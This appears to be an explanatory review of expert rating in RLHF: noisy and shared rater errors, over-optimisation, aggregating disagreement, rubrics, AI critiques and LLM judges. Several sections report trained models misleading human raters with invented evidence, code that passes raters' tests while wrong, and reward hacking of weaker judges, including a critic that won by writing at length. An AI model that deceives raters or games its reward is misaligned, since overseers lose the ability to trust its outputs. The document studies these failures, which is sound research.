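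Developers rarely know the error rate e, so they have to guess or tune it. Wang and colleagues prove that guessing too high does no harm if one answer in each pair is certainly better. But when experts split 90 to 10 and the true error rate is 20%, a guess of 25% inflates the gap from 2.2 to 3.9. The corrected penalty also gives almost no weight to pairs on which the model strongly disagrees with the rater, because many of these are mislabelled. In an expert field, though, the model might disagree because it prefers a fluent wrong answer that only one careful specialist rejected.

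### How much random error can a model tolerate?

Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in real preference datasets are noisy. Experts may make fewer errors. The Novartis chemists agreed with their own earlier choices at a kappa of 0.60, which corresponds to an error rate (e) of about 11% if every pair had a right choice and their errors were independent.

Random errors at these rates do fairly little harm to a model's performance. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), random errors in 25% of labels lowered a reward model's accuracy on one benchmark from 84.3% to 80.4%. Accuracy fell more on reasoning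 questions and difficult chats than on safety questions, so errors may do more harm in ratings of proofs and legal arguments.

Wrong labels can damage a reward model more than its accuracy shows. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped random labels in Anthropic's dialogue data and trained two reward models on it. The average reward gap halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion. But flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. The model also relied more on length as the labels got noisier. The correlation between its rewards and answer length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped.

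The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, both models lost nearly all the useful signal. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. Real raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so tests that flip labels at random may understate the harm.

Asking raters for their reasons may not expose these slips. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between chatbot answers and explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. They did not notice the switch 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. These were online participants judging unfamiliar text, and a physician might notice more often if the two answers recommended different treatments.

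### Errors that raters share

Suppose raters pass 95% of sound answers, 10% of answers with an obvious flaw and 90% of answers with a hidden one. A developer uses the pass rate as the reward, with β = 0.25. The table shows what the best possible model under RLHF would produce.

| Type of answer | Raters pass | Easy questions, before | Easy questions, after | Hard questions, before | Hard questions, after |
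|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 95% | 50% | 84% | 10% | 35% |
| Obvious flaw | 10% | 40% | 2% | 70% | 8% |
| Hidden flaw | 90% | 10% | 14% | 20% | 57% |

Training makes sound answers more common on both sets of questions, so even these ratings are useful. But on hard questions, most answers now have a hidden flaw, even though the pass rate has risen from 35% to 85%. Raters now pass 80% of the flawed answers, up from 28%, although their judgement hasn't changed, because training has removed most of the flawed answers they could recognise.

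Hiring a thousand more raters with the same blind spot would not change any number in the table. Training also rewards anything that hides an obvious flaw. For instance, if raters don't notice that a proof has skipped a crucial step by calling it "standard", training encourages the model to skip more crucial steps that way.

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared random and systematic rating errors on everyday dialogue data, using a small, old model. After ordinary DPO, the model preferred the better answer in 63.3% of test pairs. Flipping 20% of the labels at random barely changed this (62.9%), but flipping the same share in favour of shorter answers lowered it to 54.3%. One method designed for noisy labels did even worse than ordinary DPO on these length-based errors. By contrast, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*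 found that three types of noise did similar harm at the same rate. The results may differ because a model can very easily learn to prefer short answers.

### Can training teach a model to mislead raters?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with real people. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs. The reward for answers came from models trained on human ratings. The reward for programs depended on passing the two simplest available tests, because the raters usually wrote a few simple tests of their own.

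Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
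| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly improved. In the story task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed all of the rater's tests. Raters put in no less effort after the models were trained. Models trained on actual correctness misled them far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the models to mislead raters.

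Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then found serious problems in the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the program cut them to about 480. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it against the text.

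Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used general chatbot preferences, but with full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they cut the stories again, the new model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the other two experiments or the human ratings. They also accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

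In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say it was realistic to cut the story, because people with little time can't check a long text against every answer. This fairly describes some expert rating, such as when a lawyer has five minutes and can't open the cited cases. But their original paper didn't explain the choice, and cutting the story for the model as well left it little to learn except persuasion. The experiment is good evidence that persuasion can replace accuracy when the reward can't depend on the facts, but weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. None of the raters were specialists judging work in their own profession.

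### Over-optimisation

A reward model that is right about almost every answer can still fail when training selects strongly for high scores. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns an undeserved top score. A program that picks the highest-scoring of 4 answers has a 0.4% chance of picking one with the trick. With 64 answers the chance is 6%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. Picking from a few answers therefore improves the result, but as the number grows, the program mostly picks answers with the trick. Reinforcement learning can go further, because it makes a successful trick more common in later answers.

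Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the model exploits a specific weakness. Gao and colleagues described the general pattern in 2022. In Wu's summary, the reward model's score eventually diverges from true quality. In Wu's own experiment, reward models trained on increasingly noisy labels each picked the best of up to 64 answers for each of 200 prompts. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random, but the scores the reward model gave them still rose as the number of answers grew.

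Newer models can also become less accurate when trained on faulty ratings. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on contest-style mathematics problems. The reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. A model trained on the true answers instead reached 77.3%.

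The reward in this experiment was the average of eight separate votes by the judge, which removes much of the judge's random error, but the model could still exploit its consistent mistakes. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to argue against each answer, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. The critic needed a word limit because in early trials it learned to win almost every time by writing at length.

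Over-optimisation also occurs with experts' preferences. For example, a program that used the Novartis chemists' score to design molecules produced invalid ones. A chemist can spot an invalid molecule immediately, but a subtle error in a legal argument could go unnoticed for much longer.

A developer can limit the damage by raising β or by stopping early, but Kenton and colleagues point out that without true answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked. In law or medicine, the developer would need new expert ratings during training, preferably from people who don't make the same mistakes as the first group.

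### When experts hold incompatible standards

Suppose a user writes that she has stopped taking her medication for anxiety and feels fine. A chatbot could give one of three answers:

- *Firm:* it tells her to call her doctor today because stopping suddenly can be dangerous.
- *Engaged:* it asks why she stopped and how she has been, and suggests raising it at her next appointment.
- *Mixed:* it offers a sentence of sympathy and vaguely recommends talking to a professional.

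Anna puts safety first. Ben and Carla care more about keeping the user in the conversation, and they are also stricter markers.

| Answer | Anna | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Engaged | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Mixed | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.67 |

The mixed answer has the highest average rating, although nobody ranks it first and two of the three raters think it is poor. Adding raters with the same mix of views wouldn't change the result. A method that corrects for random errors could make the result worse by treating Anna's minority view as a mistake.

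Jafari and colleagues warn that averaging psychiatrists' ratings may produce "arithmetic compromises" of this sort. They also cite findings that about 1,000 carefully selected examples can be enough to adapt a model to a field, so the standards of a few experts may have a large effect. They found that the psychiatrists disagreed, but only inferred how training on the average would affect a model. Wu cites a finding that raters of general preference data disagree on more than 30% of examples for systematic reasons.

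To keep the disagreement, a developer has to store each rater's scores separately. The developer can then train a reward model with a separate output for each rater or group, or train it to predict the whole spread of scores, so that it learns that the firm answer gets one 5 and two 1s. Either way, the developer has to choose a rule for using the scores, and different rules favour different answers.

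| Rule | Answer favoured |
|---|---|
| Highest average score | Mixed |
| Majority in pairwise choices | Engaged |
| Highest score from the least satisfied rater | Mixed |
| At least 3 from every rater | None, so the case goes back to the experts |
| One standard, chosen openly by the clinic | Firm or engaged |

If the experts choose an answer instead of scoring each one, the winner changes. Ben and Carla outvote Anna in favour of the engaged answer, which she considers the worst of the three. Changing the rule can't remove the conflict altogether. Lambert points to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no voting rule can combine people's rankings and always satisfy a few basic conditions of fairness. Sending disputed cases back to the experts at least gives them a chance to write a better answer. In this example, they might agree on one that asks the user how she is and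 tells her to call her doctor today.

There is little evidence yet that methods that learn from disagreement produce better models in expert fields. Jafari and colleagues recommend them, but their study measured ratings, not the results of training. An attempt to copy nine experts' scores for business proposals largely failed, which is also discouraging.

Separate reward models also need more data. If three raters each provide 1,000 choices, a model trained on one rater's choices has a sampling error about 1.7 times as large as that of a model trained on all 3,000. Pooling is therefore better when disagreement is mostly random, and separate models when the raters' standards differ. Repeated ratings, such as those from the Novartis chemists, help distinguish the two cases.

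## What helps experts rate better?

Many aids help experts rate faster or agree more closely with each other. There is much less evidence that aids make ratings more accurate, because testing accuracy requires items whose true quality is already known.

### Pilot rounds, examples and third opinions

In a pilot round, several raters label the same small batch, discuss where they differ and revise the guidelines. This exposes confusing instructions before the expensive labelling starts. When new raters' practice labels don't match the reference answers, *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) recommends improving the guidelines over retraining the raters.

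*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, gave raters a guideline that domain experts had revised, with an example for each level of its scales. Two raters independently labelled data in repeated pilot rounds until their agreement was stable. Two people who had not helped to develop the guideline then rated 30 conversations, with agreement of 0.9 on logic and 0.78 on realism. Newcomers are a useful check because raters who go through several pilots together may learn habits that aren't in the guideline.

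Worked examples help most with borderline cases. For Proof B, the flawed proof about odd numbers, a worked example could show raters whether to treat using the same k twice as a slip or a fatal error. It would do little to help a rater who never notices the repeated k.

Raters can also learn the developers' mistakes from practice rounds. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) tests how well models clarify vague requests in computational science. Its expert rater first scored five practice cases, and the developers compared those scores with ones they had agreed on beforehand. Where the scores differed, the developers kept their own and reworded the rubric. If one of their scores was wrong, the new wording would have led the rater to repeat the error.

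Letting experts abstain keeps guesses out of the data but also removes difficult items. The *SCICONVBENCH* rater instead flagged five of 80 cases as ambiguous and scored them anyway. Flagging is usually better than abstaining because a developer who stores the flags can analyse the ratings with and without those cases.

Many projects have two experts rate each item and send disagreements to a third. If each expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no items and their errors are independent, the first two agree on 82% of items and the third decides the other 18%. The final labels are right 97% of the time, the same as with a majority vote of three, but each item needs 2.2 ratings on average instead of 3.

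In *ReportLogic* (2026), three people independently rate each pair of long research reports. A researcher with a doctorate then settles disputes by rereading both reports, the rubric and the raters' reasons. She can pick the better-supported verdict or write down which criteria decide the case. The written reasons save her time, but they may lead her to favour whichever rater argues better. An expert who reads only disputed items also never sees an error that all the raters missed.

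### What rubrics add and leave out

Raters agree very well on some rubrics. *DRBench Pro* (2026) is a test of AI research reports in 12 professional fields. Its raters made 3,695 judgements of whether a report satisfied, partly satisfied or did not satisfy a criterion, and Cohen's kappa was 0.84 before a third person settled disagreements. Each criterion described a piece of knowledge that the report had to state, and raters were not allowed to fill gaps from their own knowledge. They were therefore mostly comparing two texts, as were the Korean lawyers who marked arguments against a court's list of issues. HealthBench's physicians also judged single criteria, but many of those criteria needed clinical judgement, and the physicians' kappa was only about 0.37.

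A rubric can raise agreement among raters by leaving the hard judgement to the person who writes it. Suppose a rubric for an answer about two drugs lists four facts. Every rater who follows it will give full marks to an answer that states all four and adds an invented safe dose, even though the invented dose is the most dangerous part of the answer.

*JudgmentBench* tested whether experts recognise better work more often with a rubric or by comparing two documents. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents for 30 tasks, with instructions to make the analysis, precision and reasoning "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". Fifty-one lawyers then judged the documents, each using an expert-written rubric on some tasks and choosing the better of two documents on others.

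| | Rubric | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Better document scored higher or chosen (ties count as half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The pairwise correlation is much higher than the 66.9% suggests because about 17 lawyers judged each pairing. If each lawyer is right two-thirds of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubric scores much less. In about three-quarters of single-criterion comparisons, the better and worse documents got the same number of points.

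However, the better documents were also longer. The researchers ran 300 further comparisons in which they rewrote the weaker document to reverse which was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance is associated with length. Removing that share from the overall result would leave pairwise choice at about 56%, hardly better than the rubric, though length may have influenced the rubric scores too. Preferring longer documents may be reasonable, since thorough legal work often takes more words.

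It is also uncertain how much better the "excellent" documents were. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 pairs. The experiment therefore measures how well lawyers detect the effect of an instruction, which may differ from how well they detect bad law. The researchers suggest that lawyers could read a rubric before choosing between two documents, but they didn't test this.

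### Critiques written by an AI

A list of possible errors could save an expert hours of searching. After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing the judges of the Open Proof Corpus summaries by o4-mini, which was told to flag gaps and missing steps but not to give a verdict. The judges reported that the summaries made them considerably faster and better at finding errors.

Dekoninck and colleagues checked for bias by comparing how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. They also left the summaries out of experiments in which an LLM judge selected the proofs.

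This test could easily have missed a real bias. Suppose the judges marked 500 proofs before the change, agreeing with o4-mini on 84% of them, and 4,000 after it. If they then adopted its verdict on a fifth of the proofs where they would otherwise have disagreed, agreement would rise by about 3 percentage points, and a test of this size would miss that rise about half the time. The project also added harder problems and changed one of the models over the same period, which could have hidden a rise or produced one. Even a rise wouldn't prove bias, because agreement would also increase if the summaries helped judges notice more real errors.

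Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, had a larger reading problem. Their contest on ten questions in number theory drew 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of proofs and over a million lines of code. They built a review pipeline with four steps:

1. Scripts run the Python code and build any Lean code, noting failures and unproved statements.
2. One AI agent summarises the written proof and lists its problems. Another does the same for the code. Neither sees the other part, so a claim in the proof can't influence the reading of the code.
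3. A further agent compares the two summaries and lists conflicts.
4. A person or a language model decides whether each part is correct, partial or has major issues.

Sorani and colleagues tested the pipeline on language models only. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each graded the submissions with and without it, under similar cost limits.

| Pooled results of the three models | Proofs, without | Proofs, with | Code, without | Code, with |
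|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as the human reviewer | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Called correct when the reviewer found faults | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

The pipeline clearly helped with code, although a grader who always answered "partial" would also have matched the reviewers on 54.2% of the code. On proofs, the pipeline mainly made the models stricter. They marked down 35.8% of correct proofs with it and 28.4% without it.

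The human verdicts are a doubtful standard here. The reviewers evaluated the submissions in full, but for everything except Lean code they also consulted AI summaries, paid special attention to the flagged issues and asked OpenAI's Codex questions. Only one person judged each part. If a summary missed a flaw and the reviewer then missed it too, a model that also missed it would be counted as correct.

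Neither project had experts judge the same proofs with and without the summaries, so their results don't show how often experts follow an AI's mistakes. An expert might accept a false objection, or might check the five flagged steps carefully and skim the rest, where the real error is. Asking experts for a provisional verdict before showing them the critique would at least record which opinions the critique changed.

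In debate, AI systems argue for and against an answer, and the judge decides after reading both sides, in the hope that each side will expose the other's mistakes. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models judging other language models, such as the critic that kept a mathematics model accurate for longer during training. A physician or mathematician might handle a persuasive but false objection better or worse than these judges do.

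### Sending experts fewer wrong answers

When most of an AI's solutions are wrong, experts spend most of their time rejecting them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, propose a filter that removes as many wrong solutions as possible while discarding no more than a small share of the right ones, such as 5%. The goal is one-sided because losing a rare correct solution costs more than reading another wrong one. The experts' workload is

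solutions read per correct one kept = 1 + (share wrong × share of wrong ones passed) / (share correct × share of correct ones kept)

If 5% of solutions are correct, experts without a filter read an average of 20 solutions for each correct one. A filter that keeps 95% of the correct solutions and rejects 35.9% of the wrong ones lowers this to 13.8. A filter that keeps the same share of correct solutions but rejects 58.0% of the wrong ones lowers it to 9.4. At First Proof's rough figure of 12 hours per solution, the second filter saves 53 more hours of expert time per correct solution than the first.

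Nie and colleagues' method, OSVerify, relies on the idea that it is easier to check an alleged error than to find one. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the solution into two parts and each part into two again. With the full text, this gives up to seven pieces to search.
2. The model lists possible errors in each piece, with the whole problem and solution still in view.
3. A validator, which is also a language model, takes one alleged error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It repeats this 16 times for each error.
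4. The solution's score is the largest share of "serious" votes that any single error received.
5. The filter rejects solutions whose score reaches a threshold, and experts read the rest.

If one alleged error gets 12 of 16 possible votes as serious and no other error gets more than three, the score is 0.75. The other errors' lower scores don't matter, because one serious error is enough to invalidate a proof.

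The table compares OSVerify with simple voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times. Both used the open model GPT-OSS-120B and could reject at most 5% of correct solutions.

| Share of wrong solutions rejected | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (contest problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (contest problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
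| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Nie and colleagues also applied the method to a debate between language models on Hard2Verify. Checking each error the debaters raised increased the rejection rate for wrong solutions from 78.8% to 84.6%.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions they measured the results on. With new solutions, the same threshold might discard more than 5% of the correct ones, and nobody would notice unless experts also read a sample of the discarded solutions.

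The validator was also trained to treat every alleged error in a solution labelled correct as harmless. Some of the training proofs came from the Open Proof Corpus, whose judges overlooked some errors, so the validator learned to dismiss those real flaws. The filter changes what experts see, because the wrong solutions that pass it are those whose flaws a language model couldn't confirm. Experts should therefore expect fewer obvious mistakes and read more slowly.

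With stronger models, the method has found errors that people missed. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still held after corrections. It also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. Confirmed errors don't show how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss.

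Developers can also save experts' time by choosing what to ask them. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a Thomson Reuters model for legal, tax and journalistic work. They steered their experts towards subjects that the existing training data barely covered, which avoids paying a tax lawyer for yet another example of a familiar question. But a rare question may still be easy for the model, so it makes sense to check first whether the model gets it wrong.

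### Making a proof easier to check

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a proof before checking it. A language model divides the proof into short modules, each with its assumptions, conclusion and an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. The model then checks each module separately, taking as given the results that module depends on. Another step decides which of the reported problems matter. A formal proof in Lean would give a stronger guarantee, but much research mathematics is still very hard to translate into Lean.

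In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as meaning that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign, but {3, −5} is a counterexample. In a long proof, a reader may remember the early result only roughly and accept the later step. The rewritten module states the early result right beside the argument that misuses it, and the model found the error.

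Barkallah and colleagues built two collections of research proofs to test pseudo-formalisation. One contains 100 papers whose authors later corrected a known error. Pseudo-formalisation found more of these errors than the same model did when reading the proofs directly, but after eight attempts both methods still missed roughly 40% of them.

The other collection comes from First Proof's June reports. Barkallah and colleagues dropped one system, whose proofs had many errors, and kept only solutions that every referee had called essentially flawless or every referee had sent back for major revisions. This left 16 of the 39 solutions, 13 of them flawed. The selection gives clean labels, but it removes solutions that experts disagreed on or that needed only minor revisions. A verifier could get 13 verdicts right by rejecting everything, and could do well without being able to tell a repairable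 gap from a fatal one.

On these 16 proofs, one run of the method found 66% of the 24 errors that referees had reported, compared with 54% for a direct reading, a difference of about three errors. In both cases, about three-quarters of the objections were valid. GPT-5.5 combined the referees' comments into the list of errors, searched the proofs for errors and decided which objections matched the list, so the same misunderstanding could have affected all three steps.

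The rewritten format might help human referees too, because it shows exactly what each step assumes. Barkallah and colleagues didn't test this. A referee would also have to check that the rewriting hadn't fixed or added any errors.

### Replacing the expert with an LLM judge

In 2024 language models were poor substitutes for specialist raters. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4, making the same choices, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%.

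Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the specialists by 4 percentage points in each field. That is only one question out of 25, so the gain may well be chance. The written explanations are more informative. GPT-4 tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the specialists wanted answers a client could absorb. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems.

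Newer models judge some tasks much better, and GPT-5 matches human marks on contest proofs about as often as a second person does. Results for professional work are more mixed. In *JudgmentBench*, GPT-5.4's rankings from pairwise choices had an average correlation of only 0.38 with the lawyers' rankings, while those of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.61. The smaller model isn't necessarily the better judge, because each task had only three quality levels to rank, so one swap changes the correlation a great deal.

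In *ShiJianBench*, agreement between the LLM judge and the experts' settled labels was 0.89 for logic and 0.7 for realism. But the developers had refined the judge's instructions on the same 300 conversations, which probably inflated both figures. In *SCICONVBENCH*, one expert supplied all the reference labels, so where the judge disagreed with a label, either the judge or the expert could be wrong.

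Agreement among several LLM judges is even weaker evidence. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* rebuilt its preference pairs using other models' labels, and 91.7% kept the same preferred answer while only 1.2% reversed. This shows that the choice of model hardly matters for that data, but not that a lawyer would agree with the labels.

### How to test an aid

A fair test of a rating aid uses items already known to be correct or flawed, such as checked proofs with planted flaws, and randomly assigns which items each expert judges with the aid. If the aid is an AI critique, the test must include some flaws that the AI misses and some sound items paired with a false objection. The developer then compares how many flaws experts miss, how many sound items they reject and how long they take, with and without the aid.

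An average over all the flaws can hide the most important result. Suppose experts catch the following shares:

| | Without the AI's list | With the AI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws on the list | 70% | 90% |
| Flaws the AI missed | 70% | 50% |

If an AI lists 80% of the flaws, experts who see the list catch 82%, and the list seems to help. But a model trained on their ratings gets more reward for flaws that the AI misses, so those flaws become more common in its output. Once the AI lists only 30% of the flaws, experts who see the list catch 62%, fewer than they would without it.

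The test therefore needs plenty of flaws that the AI misses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 90 judgements of such flaws with the aid and 90 without. The judgements should come from many experts and cover many flaws, because one careless rater or one very obvious flaw could otherwise decide the result.
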